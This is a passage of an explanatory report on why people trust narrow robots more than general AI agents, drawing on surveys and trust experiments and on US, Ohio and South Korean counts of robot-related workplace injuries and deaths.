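Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through their own networks and through addresses from journals and conferences. They contacted about 450 people and kept the answers of 119. Of these, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities in AI, 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. They counted all 119 as experts in the results. Expertise in AI isn't expertise in aviation safety, so a low risk rating for self-flying planes from this group is weak evidence of what people who certify aircraft would say.

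Pew Research Center defined experts as people who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work related to AI. The conferences ranged from large research meetings to events on AI in finance and government, and none was devoted to robotics. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% completed the survey. Pew warns that the results represent only those who responded.

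The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers, were far more pessimistic than those in Pew's survey. For 18 of the 24 categories, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks. In Pew's survey, 20% of experts thought it very or extremely likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35% of the public.

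The two results are closer than they look. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the financial loss is much easier to imagine. Pew's experts also chose from verbal labels, and another 30% called major harm "somewhat likely". Still, a panel assembled to rank AI risks probably contains more people who study those risks than a list of conference speakers does, so AI experts can appear optimistic or alarmed depending on which group is surveyed.

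Demographics explain some of the difference between experts and the public, but not all of it. In Brauner and colleagues' study, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and the experts were much younger. In Pew's survey, men were more enthusiastic about AI than women, among both experts and the public. But 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 7% of women in the public. The same was true of 53% of male experts and 15% of men in the public.

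People who work on a technology may see less risk in it because they understand it better, because they already liked it when they chose the field, or because their careers depend on its success. The surveys can't separate these explanations, but Pew Research Center's comparison of experts by employer offers a clue. It found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private firms. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so they differed most over the conduct of companies like the ones where the second group works.

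However, working in industry can't explain most of the experts' general optimism. In the same survey, 54% of company experts and 45% of university experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. University researchers also have a stake in AI, through grants and reputations, but they don't usually profit from selling it.

Self-interest shows more directly in answers about training data. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, recruited through university email lists, social media and personal contacts. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help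 practitioners' careers. But 64% of the practitioners opposed the practice, so a professional stake doesn't reliably predict an individual expert's view.

Engineers who build humanoid robots have a similar reason to play down the danger of a robot falling, but they are also more likely to have seen it happen.

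## Why might a narrow physical task seem safer than a general agent?

Psychologists have several explanations for why people trust some machines and doubt others. Some predict more trust in a robot with one job than in a general software agent, and others predict more fear of the robot. No known experiment has tested any of these explanations by asking the same people to judge both a single-task robot and a general agent. There is also a good argument that it is reasonable to see the robot as safer, but the argument depends on the robot's task being fixed, not on its having a body.

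### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who reviewed the field in *Perception of risk* (1987), helped develop the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on qualities such as how fatal, controllable or new they are. Researchers then look for the qualities that go with high perceived risk. The classic studies found two main factors: dread, which covers hazards that seem deadly and hard to think about calmly, and unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new or poorly understood.

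Dread should make people fear a robot arm, while unfamiliarity should make them doubt an AI agent. The arm can kill someone instantly, but it's a familiar kind of machine and people can step away from it. An agent that deletes files is less frightening, but it is newer and its mistakes may stay hidden for weeks.

Dread seems to matter more than unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks on nine qualities, which together explained 82% of the differences in perceived risk. A single dimension close to dread accounted for most of this, with a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. Unfamiliarity did not emerge as a clear second factor, and some of the ratings of newness and knowledge were correlated with dread. This points towards greater fear of robots, which fits the British polls in which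 driverless cars and autonomous weapons caused the most concern. But the list included "artificial intelligence" as a single item, so the study can't show how people would rate a robot arm and an agent separately.

People may not have separate intuitions about narrow robots and general agents. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of a Pew survey of Americans, notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others. Someone who fears robots probably worries about agents too, though perhaps not equally.

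### Tasks with a right answer

Loading a lathe has a clearer right answer than closing dormant accounts. If people trust machines more with clear-cut tasks, they should trust the narrow robot more than the general agent.

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports evidence from six experiments, with more than 56,000 participants, that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks than with subjective ones. The paper calls a task objective if it involves measurable facts and subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition. One experiment advertised dating advice and financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked the human's advertisement and 0.5% clicked the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were almost equal, at 1.8% and 1.6%.

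Describing a task differently can also change how much people rely on an algorithm. In another experiment, participants could use an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that they depend on feelings. Measured reliance was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The difference almost disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. An agent's maker might therefore gain trust by describing its work as data processing.

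These experiments were about advice from software, so they don't show that people trust robots. Castelo and colleagues also found that people rely less on algorithms when the stakes are high, which suggests they may be less willing to trust a machine that could crush a hand.

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, address the contrast more directly. In March 2025 they asked 923 people in Switzerland about 17 tasks. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how objective each task was, how risky an error would be, and how much of the work AI should do instead of a human. The table gives the averages for eight tasks.

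| Task | Preferred share for AI | Objectivity | Risk if there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 |
| Programming software | 62 | 62 | 52 |
| Grading a school maths exam | 49 | 69 | 42 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 60 | 71 |
| Selecting a candidate for a job | 26 | 52 | 53 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |

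People saw driving and programming as about equally objective, yet they wanted AI to do 62% of the programming and only 28% of the driving. One in five wanted no AI in driving, compared with one in 25 for programming.

Michel and Siegrist fitted an equation to the 17 averages. The preferred share for AI rose by 1.06 points for each point of objectivity and fell as risk increased. Together, the two ratings explained half of the variation between tasks. The published coefficient for risk is −0.07, but that lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint for about −0.66. If the coefficient is −0.66, objectivity and risk account for about 15 points of the 33-point gap between programming and driving.

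Michel and Siegrist point out that people were most willing to use AI for tasks that humans already do on a computer. This predicts more trust in software than in robots, so something else must help explain why a narrow physical task can seem safer than a general agent.

The survey's only physical task is driving on public roads, which is much less narrow than loading a lathe. Participants also said how much AI they wanted, not how safe they thought it was. Still, the result goes against the idea that people trust AI more when it has a body and a clear job.

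### Tasks that people find easy

Most people can pick up a cup without thinking but find tax returns hard. If they assume that the same tasks are easy for machines, they will expect a robot to handle cups reliably and doubt that software can do their taxes.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls this assumption a fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and traces the opposite view to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around, which is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had a very long time to refine human senses and movement, while deliberate reasoning is recent. People use their senses and muscles so well that they don't notice how difficult this is.

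The fallacy would lead people to trust robots too much, at least in their competence. But Mitchell takes her examples mostly from AI researchers and doesn't test the idea on the public. One example is Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

Michel and Siegrist's results don't fit this explanation well. Most adults find driving easier than programming or forecasting the weather, but the participants wanted much more AI in programming and forecasting (62% each) than in driving. That doesn't rule out the fallacy, since someone can believe that a car drives itself easily and still not want to ride in it. The fallacy is a plausible but untested explanation of why people trust robots.

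A factory also avoids much of the difficulty described by Moravec's paradox, because an arm needs very little perception when every blank arrives in the same place. The same arm would struggle in a kitchen where someone has moved the cups, so people who have seen robots work well in factories may overestimate what they can do elsewhere.

Mitchell describes a related mistake, the belief that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. People who make this mistake would trust general agents more after seeing an impressive narrow machine, which would weaken the contrast between trust in narrow robots and doubt about general agents.

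### Visible mistakes

Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly has probably seen it get something wrong, but few people have watched a factory robot arm drop a part. If seeing a machine make mistakes lowers people's trust in it, they would likely doubt the chatbot more, even if the arm fails just as often.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of how people react to such mistakes. In the first, 361 participants used information from real applications to predict how well MBA students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 predictions by a statistical model and the true results, some saw the results of their own predictions, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each participant then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

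The model was better in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the MBA task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task that involved ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who saw both sets of predictions, although 83% of them had seen the model do better than the human.

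Confidence ratings show a similar pattern. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in themselves was 2.70 without seeing their own mistakes and 2.47 after seeing them, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is the expectation that a machine should never fail, which *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls a "perfect automation schema". Someone with that expectation will treat one error as proof that the whole system is defective.

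People don't distrust software from the start, though. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

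People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it supposedly came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means, for example, that someone who estimated 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would revise the estimate to 152, moving 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice. The results were similar for predicting song rankings (0.37 for an algorithm, 0.21 for people) and romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26).

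Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than human advice, so they overestimated the public's distrust of software.

In a further experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and between the algorithm and their own estimate, 66% did. By contrast, seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

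Logg and colleagues explain why the two sets of experiments are compatible. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it perform.

Recent work suggests that people are cautious about AI advice but don't necessarily reject it. In two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice from AI than from a human and seemed to need more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with it. In one experiment, they also agreed with AI less often on difficult cases. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on generative AI, argues that reactions to errors vary more than the early studies implied. People who notice a language model's mistake may keep using it, but differently. With an agent, they might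 check its work or give it easier jobs.

This explanation would account for doubts about agents, but it isn't specific to software. A video of a humanoid falling over could damage trust in robots in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested whether people lose more trust in a robot or an agent after seeing both make matching errors. The experiments also concern accuracy, so they better explain why people might call an agent unreliable than why they would call a robot safe.

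### Following a faulty robot

In one well-known experiment, people trusted a robot even after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and in some cases made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before reaching the right one.

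The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door people had entered through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes earlier.

The researchers also told some participants that the robot had broken down, and these people followed it too. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question its directions. Even then, some followed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

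Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other, less worrying explanations. Participants may have guessed that there was no real fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, still held in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

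The experiment gives reason to expect people to trust robots, but it can't show that the robot's body caused that trust, because no participants got the same bad directions from a phone app. Participants also only had to decide whether to trust the robot's guidance, not whether the robot itself might injure them, which is the usual worry about a robot arm.

### Perceived minds

A general agent might worry people because it seems to have plans of its own, while a robot arm seems to be only a tool. Psychologists call this impression of having plans "perceived agency", and it predicts more doubt about any system that appears to think for itself.

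Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each person saw half of them, with a picture and a short description. The agency score, from 0 to 100, combined ratings of each one's ability to plan and work towards goals and its ability to control itself.

The scores for robots and software overlap. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored lowest of the AI systems, at 22, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest, at 39. But a Tesla with self-driving software and a talking humanoid called Sophia scored higher than Siri and Alexa. AlphaZero, which only plays board games, ranked above ChatGPT, so a wider range of tasks didn't always mean a higher score.

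The explanation does fit one pair of systems. People rated AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out, higher on agency than the Roomba robot vacuum. But they also rated Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, higher than the Roomba. Spot and AgentGPT both work with some autonomy, which seems to matter more than whether they have a body.

Ladak and colleagues also measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for each system to harm a person and how much it would deserve responsibility for a bad outcome. Among the AI systems, the self-driving car scored highest, at 55, and the Roomba lowest, at 23. Cicero ranked near the bottom despite its high score for planning. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the harm a system could do, which is severe for a car and slight for a board-game program.

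They did not ask whether any system was safe or reliable, so their study is only an indirect test. Michel and Siegrist found that participants wanted more AI involvement if they thought AI was competent and fair, but believing that AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice made no significant difference. Perceived agency may still affect how people feel about agents, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that it explains the contrast.

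### When the intuition is reasonable

People may also trust a narrow robot because a fixed task is easier to check. An engineer can read a robot arm's program, watch the whole cycle and list the places where it could trap a hand. A software agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a tester can try only a sample of what it might do. A fixed task also keeps unfamiliar situations rare. Mitchell notes that AI systems based on deep learning can make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data.

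An engineer can also limit the worst outcome. An arm fixed to the floor can't hit anyone outside its reach, and the factory can restrict its speed and force. The arm can still cause serious harm, but the people at risk are easy to identify. It is much harder to list everything that could go wrong with an agent that has access to email, payments and shared files, because the agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned.

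Finally, a repeated task makes it possible to count cycles and injuries. If a machine completes n similar cycles without an injury, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the chance of injury is below about 3/n per cycle. An arm that loads 1,000 parts a shift for 300 shifts completes 300,000 cycles. If no one is injured, the upper limit is about 1 in 100,000 per cycle, which still allows one injury every 100 shifts. A clean record from 1,000 identical arms over the same period would lower the limit to one injury every 100,000 shifts.

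The calculation works only if future conditions resemble past ones. The count has to start again if the arm gets a new tool or program, or if a worker begins reaching in to clear jams. An agent's circumstances change with almost every request, so 300,000 successful tasks are much weaker evidence about the next one, especially if an administrator has just given it access to the payroll.

All three arguments depend on the task being fixed, so they apply equally to a spam filter, which has no body, and fail for a general-purpose humanoid in a home. They also justify trusting a narrow machine only after someone has inspected it, set its limits and kept the record. Nobody has shown that people who assume robots are safe have any of this in mind.

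## How often do robots injure people at work, and how?

Robots rarely kill people at work. The fullest American count found 41 deaths in 26 years. In the last five of those years, about one person died each year for every 130,000 industrial robots in use. Injuries are much more common, though most are minor. The true totals are unknown because the American injury records behind these counts had no code for robots. Researchers instead searched accident descriptions for words such as "robot".

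At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, when someone had gone in to clean, repair or unjam the machine. The strongest reason to trust a narrow robot is that its task is fixed, but in these cases the usual routine no longer applied.

### Three American counts

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses a federal census of workplace deaths that draws on death certificates, news reports and government files. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that OSHA collects. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers claims to Ohio's state-run insurance system, which pays for injured workers' medical care and part of their lost wages.

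| Study | What it counts | What it misses | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths of US workers, 1992–2017 | Deaths whose descriptions lack the search words | 41 deaths: 34 involved stationary robots, 32 involved contact with a robot moving under its own power, and 24 happened during maintenance |
| Sanders and colleagues | Amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, 2015–2022 | Less severe injuries, and states outside federal OSHA's jurisdiction | 77 accidents: 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones |
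| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | The self-employed, most very large employers, and injuries nobody claimed for | 1,076 claims, 85% of them medical-only, with yearly claims down 51% |

A medical-only claim is one in which the worker missed seven or fewer days of work. The categories in Layne's count overlap, because one death can involve a stationary robot, direct contact and maintenance.

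In Sanders and colleagues' data, stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet. Workers often lose fingers because the robot pinches or pins them, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.

These numbers are small compared with those for other dangers at work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) recorded 410 workplace deaths from drug or alcohol overdoses in 2024 alone. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* found 2,101 severe injuries in that one industry between January 2015 and July 2022, using the same OSHA reports that contained 77 robot accidents over almost the same period. But these counts don't account for hours of exposure, so they don't show whether an hour working beside a robot is safer than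 an hour working in oil and gas extraction.

The Ohio claims suggest that many fairly serious robot injuries never appear in the OSHA reports. Ohio alone had 159 claims in which the worker missed at least eight days, or about eight claims a year, while Sanders and colleagues found fewer than ten accidents a year across all the states under federal OSHA. A worker who breaks a hand and misses a month of work, but isn't hospitalized, would count in Ohio's figures but not in OSHA's.

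The Ohio claims miss deaths. Layne found six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, while the claims from 2001 to 2020 include only one. Some of the six may have happened before 2001, and others may have happened at large companies that insure themselves, which Ohio's state system doesn't cover. At least 29 of the 41 deaths Layne found overall were at employers with more than 100 workers.

### The missing robot code

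When an American worker dies on the job, officials record the source of the injury with a standard code. Layne found no code that meant only "robot". A death caused by a surgical robot, for instance, would get the same code as deaths caused by many other kinds of medical equipment. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe the same gap in injury records in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. Investigators in Washington State also search for keywords to find cases.

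Layne's keyword search could find only cases whose written records contained the search terms. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 cases, and other terms, such as "driverless", identified the other five. Layne did not search for words such as "manipulator" and "effector", and believes the count is too low. BLS was considering a separate code for robots when the study came out in 2023.

Suresh and colleagues used a longer list of search words, including "cobot" and "teach pendant", which picked up many irrelevant claims. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results to decide whether a robot was involved, and they kept 45%.

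The descriptions also became more detailed over time, which can create false trends. In Layne's data, the share of death descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. The share that named the type of robot rose just as sharply, from 53% to 91%. Better record-keeping probably explains much of both increases, though maintenance may also have become relatively more dangerous. Because less detailed descriptions may leave out maintenance, the figure of 24 maintenance deaths is a minimum.

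### What the Ohio claims can and can't show

The median claim for the Ohio injuries cost $532, and the most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises. But six workers were injured so badly that they could never return to any job, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total.

"Robot-related" claims include some injuries in which the robot didn't hit anyone. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, and overexertion and similar strains, such as a worker hurting their back while loading parts into a robot, accounted for 21%. Another 11% were falls, slips and trips. In 19% of claims, the robot had no power at the time.

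The study classes 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", meaning that the worker was doing a task with a robot, such as assembly, welding or moving materials. Reviewers assigned this label after reading a description of one to three sentences, which would seldom reveal whether the robot was a cobot. The figure therefore doesn't show that cobots cause three-quarters of robot injuries, though a reader could easily conclude this because the paper's summary describes the claims as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications".

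Someone who feeds metal parts to an ordinary welding robot could fit this definition. The claims also go back to 2001, while Suresh and colleagues date the standards for collaborative arms to 2012 and 2016. Many of the robots must therefore have been conventional. The study gives no injury count for cobots.

The evidence on cages is also limited. In 55% of claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had a cage. Of the other 486 claims, 69% involved an uncaged robot. That doesn't show that cages prevent injuries, because nobody knows what share of Ohio's robots had cages or whether the unclear claims would follow the same pattern. A "caged" robot may also have injured someone who was inside the cage.

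The fall in claims is better evidence that workplaces became safer. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues partly attribute the fall to safety standards, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the employers. A loss of factory jobs or a general decline in compensation claims would also have reduced the count.

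Results for single industries are weaker still. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Claims in services rose from six to eight. Suresh and colleagues say this trend deserves attention, but a rise that small could easily be chance. Most of the service-sector claims came from temporary workers, the large majority of whom were working in factories.

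### How people end up within the robot's reach

The first known death caused by a robot in the United States happened at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. Automated vehicles there fetched parts from storage racks, as Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. The inventory system had a problem, so 25-year-old Robert Williams went to get the parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a rack while the one-ton vehicles were still running, and one vehicle's arm crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

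Five years later, a robot killed a 34-year-old man who ran an automated die-casting system. The robot took cast parts out of one machine and passed them to another for trimming. The operator had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. The safety rail around the robot had an interlocked entrance designed to make the robot safe before anyone went in.

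The man instead crossed the rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and left the robot running. Posch writes that the man apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe. The back of the robot then pinned him against what OSHA's *Robotics* page calls a "steel safety pole". He knew the casting process well but misjudged how the robot's body moved when its arm was working elsewhere.

A fence can't protect people from a robot that travels around a building. In 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State heard an alarm from a driverless forklift, which had sensed an object in its way and stopped. Schoonover and colleagues report that investigators think a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and caught on the forks.

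The forklift would restart by itself once the obstruction was gone, unless someone first pressed the emergency stop. The coordinator apparently didn't press it. He probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered, and pulled the plastic free. The forklift restarted, and the forks came down and crushed him.

None of these accounts describes a breakdown in the robot that killed the person. The forklift detected the obstruction and stopped correctly. As with Leveson's Mars lander, the machines worked as designed and still caused a disaster. Better reliability would have helped mainly by giving people fewer reasons to go near the machines. Of the 17 maintenance deaths for which Layne's study describes the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

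Injuries in South Korean records follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but these too involved abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. In just over half of all accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body.

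Lee and colleagues name unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents. That category includes entering a dangerous area, so it covers many people who were trying to restart a stopped production line. Assigning a cause is partly a matter of judgement. In the forklift case, an investigator might blame either the worker for not pressing the emergency stop or a design that let an exchange of signals between sensor and motor restart the vehicle with a man underneath it.

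### Deaths per robot

Layne's 41 deaths in 26 years come to about 1.6 a year. To turn this into a rate, one needs to know how many robots were in use. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes estimates, and JARA's *Operational stock 2018*, a table from the Japan Robot Association, reproduces them. It puts the number in the United States at 234,245 at the end of 2015, the middle year of the last period that Layne studied. Nine people died in that five-year period, or 1.8 a year:

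1.8 deaths ÷ 234,245 robots = 0.0000077 deaths per robot per year

That is one death a year for every 130,000 robots. With only nine deaths, chance could easily change this rate. The usual 95% range for a count of nine is about 4 to 17, or from one death a year per 285,000 robots to one per 69,000.

The death and robot counts also cover different machines. IFR's figure includes only industrial robots that handle or manipulate things, while Layne also counted deaths involving driverless forklifts and other mobile machines. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths. If the same proportion held in 2013–2017, the rate for stationary robots would be about one death per 157,000.

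Other measures of exposure change the result much more. The table shows the rates when the same deaths are divided by hours or workers, and when injuries are counted instead of deaths. The hours and the numbers of workers per robot are assumptions made only to show the effect.

| Harm | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013–2017 | Robots in use in 2015 | 1 a year per 130,000 robots |
| US deaths, 2013–2017 | Hours, if each robot runs 4,000 hours a year | 1 per 520 million robot-hours |
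| US deaths, 2013–2017 | Workers, if two people work near each robot | 0.4 a year per 100,000 workers |
| US deaths, 2013–2017 | Workers, if one person looks after ten robots | 7.7 a year per 100,000 workers |
| Severe US accidents with stationary robots, 2015–2022 | Robots in use in 2018 | 1 a year per 42,000 robots |
| South Korean accidents, 2009–2019 | Robots in use in 2015 | 1 a year per 6,300 robots |

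The death rate per worker is 20 times higher if one technician looks after ten robots than if each robot has two people near it, although the deaths and the robots are the same. BLS reports 12.5 deaths from all causes per 100,000 full-time workers in transport and material moving in 2024. The technician would face more than half that risk from robots alone, while robots would add very little to the risk of death for workers who share one robot between two.

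"Installed" robots can mean all those in use or only those added in a given year. RoboticsTomorrow's *Record 293,000 Robots In United States’ Factories* (2020) reports that 293,000 robots were in use in 2019 and 33,300 were shipped that year. Dividing deaths by the number shipped instead of the number in use would make the death rate look almost nine times as high.

Time spent near the robot would be a better measure of exposure, especially if it separated normal running from maintenance. Of the 41 deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. If maintenance took up 5% of the hours that people spent near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as any other hour near a robot. No national dataset records these hours, so the true ratio is unknown, but an average over all robot-hours would greatly understate the danger to technicians who go inside the fence.

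The rate for severe accidents is probably too low, because it divides accidents in states under federal OSHA by robots in the whole country, including states such as Michigan that run their own safety agencies.

The risk of death per robot has probably fallen. Layne found seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years, with no clear trend, while yearly installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The older descriptions were less detailed, so the search probably missed more of the early deaths, which would mean the risk fell more steeply than these counts suggest.

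But we can learn little from these deaths about newer kinds of robot. Layne notes that most of them appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. A low death rate among fenced arms is no evidence that a robot without a fence would be equally safe. The data also end in 2017, and American factories have since bought many more robots, including almost 38,500 in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

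### Comparing countries

South Korea's rate in the table is almost seven times the American rate for severe accidents, but much of that gap could come from different definitions. The American figure includes only accidents that caused an amputation, a lost eye or a hospital stay, while the Korean figure covers reported accidents in which a robot injured an operator.

Lee and colleagues repeat a claim that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations. A count of accidents means little without the number of robots in each country. South Korea had 210,458 industrial robots in 2015, according to JARA, compared with 182,632 in Germany and 32,161 in France. At the same accident rate per robot, South Korea would have more than six times as many accidents as France.

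Workers' exposure to robots also varies by country. IFR reports 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, against 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. If robots in all three countries were equally safe, a South Korean factory worker would still be about 2.7 times as likely as a German or Japanese one to have a robot accident, because there are more robots per worker.

Japan's best-known case is similar to the American deaths. In 1981, maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. Posch reports that he accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him, and that his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off. Layne also cites OSHA's summary of Japanese and Swedish research, which found that many robot injuries happen during repair, testing, setup or programming.

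### Do robots reduce injuries overall?

All the figures so far cover the harm that robots cause but not the harm they prevent. Over ten years, a robot that takes over a stamping press may injure one technician and save several operators from losing fingers. To find the net effect, researchers must count all injuries in a workplace or industry, whether or not a robot was involved.

The available studies mostly find a modest safety benefit from robots. IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* describes research on European industries from 2011 to 2019, in which growth in robot use was associated with a fall of about 4.3% in the rate of fatal accidents and 3.2% in the rate of injuries. The researchers accounted for changes in employment, so the declines don't simply reflect having fewer workers. Still, the association doesn't prove that robots caused the declines, and IFR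 represents the robot industry.

Research on Germany has found similar results. Suresh and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Gihleb, Giuntella and others, which found that exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. These results concern strain and long-term health more than sudden accidents, and they are consistent with the idea that robots often take over the heaviest work.

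The effect of robots on injury rates may depend on how well a country or firm manages their introduction. Suresh and colleagues also cite evidence from developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later as safety regulation took effect. In those first years, workers may have little training on unfamiliar machines, and robots may not yet have changed the jobs they eventually make safer.

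In warehouses, a robot can also contribute to an injury without touching anyone. A mobile robot that brings shelves to a worker saves a lot of walking, but the worker may then have to pick items much faster. If the pace rose from 100 items an hour to 300, and better shelf height halved the chance of a strain per item, the worker would still suffer 50% more strains per hour.

The three American datasets are badly suited to detecting injuries caused by work pace. A worker who hurts a shoulder after months of fast picking may file a claim without mentioning a robot, so a keyword search would miss it. Only four of the 1,076 Ohio claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. To measure the effect of work pace, researchers would have to compare all injuries per hour worked in similar warehouses with and without robots, and record how fast people worked in each.

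## What keeps a robot arm from hurting the person beside it?

A robot arm can work safely beside a person if it stops before reaching them, or if it moves slowly enough that a collision does little harm. Engineers can calculate the required distance and speed. They also run the stop on a separate control system, so it still works if the program for the job fails. But researchers dispute some of the force limits, the usual collision formula can be badly wrong for a trapped hand, and someone has to measure the forces in each installation.

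### From risk assessment to measurement

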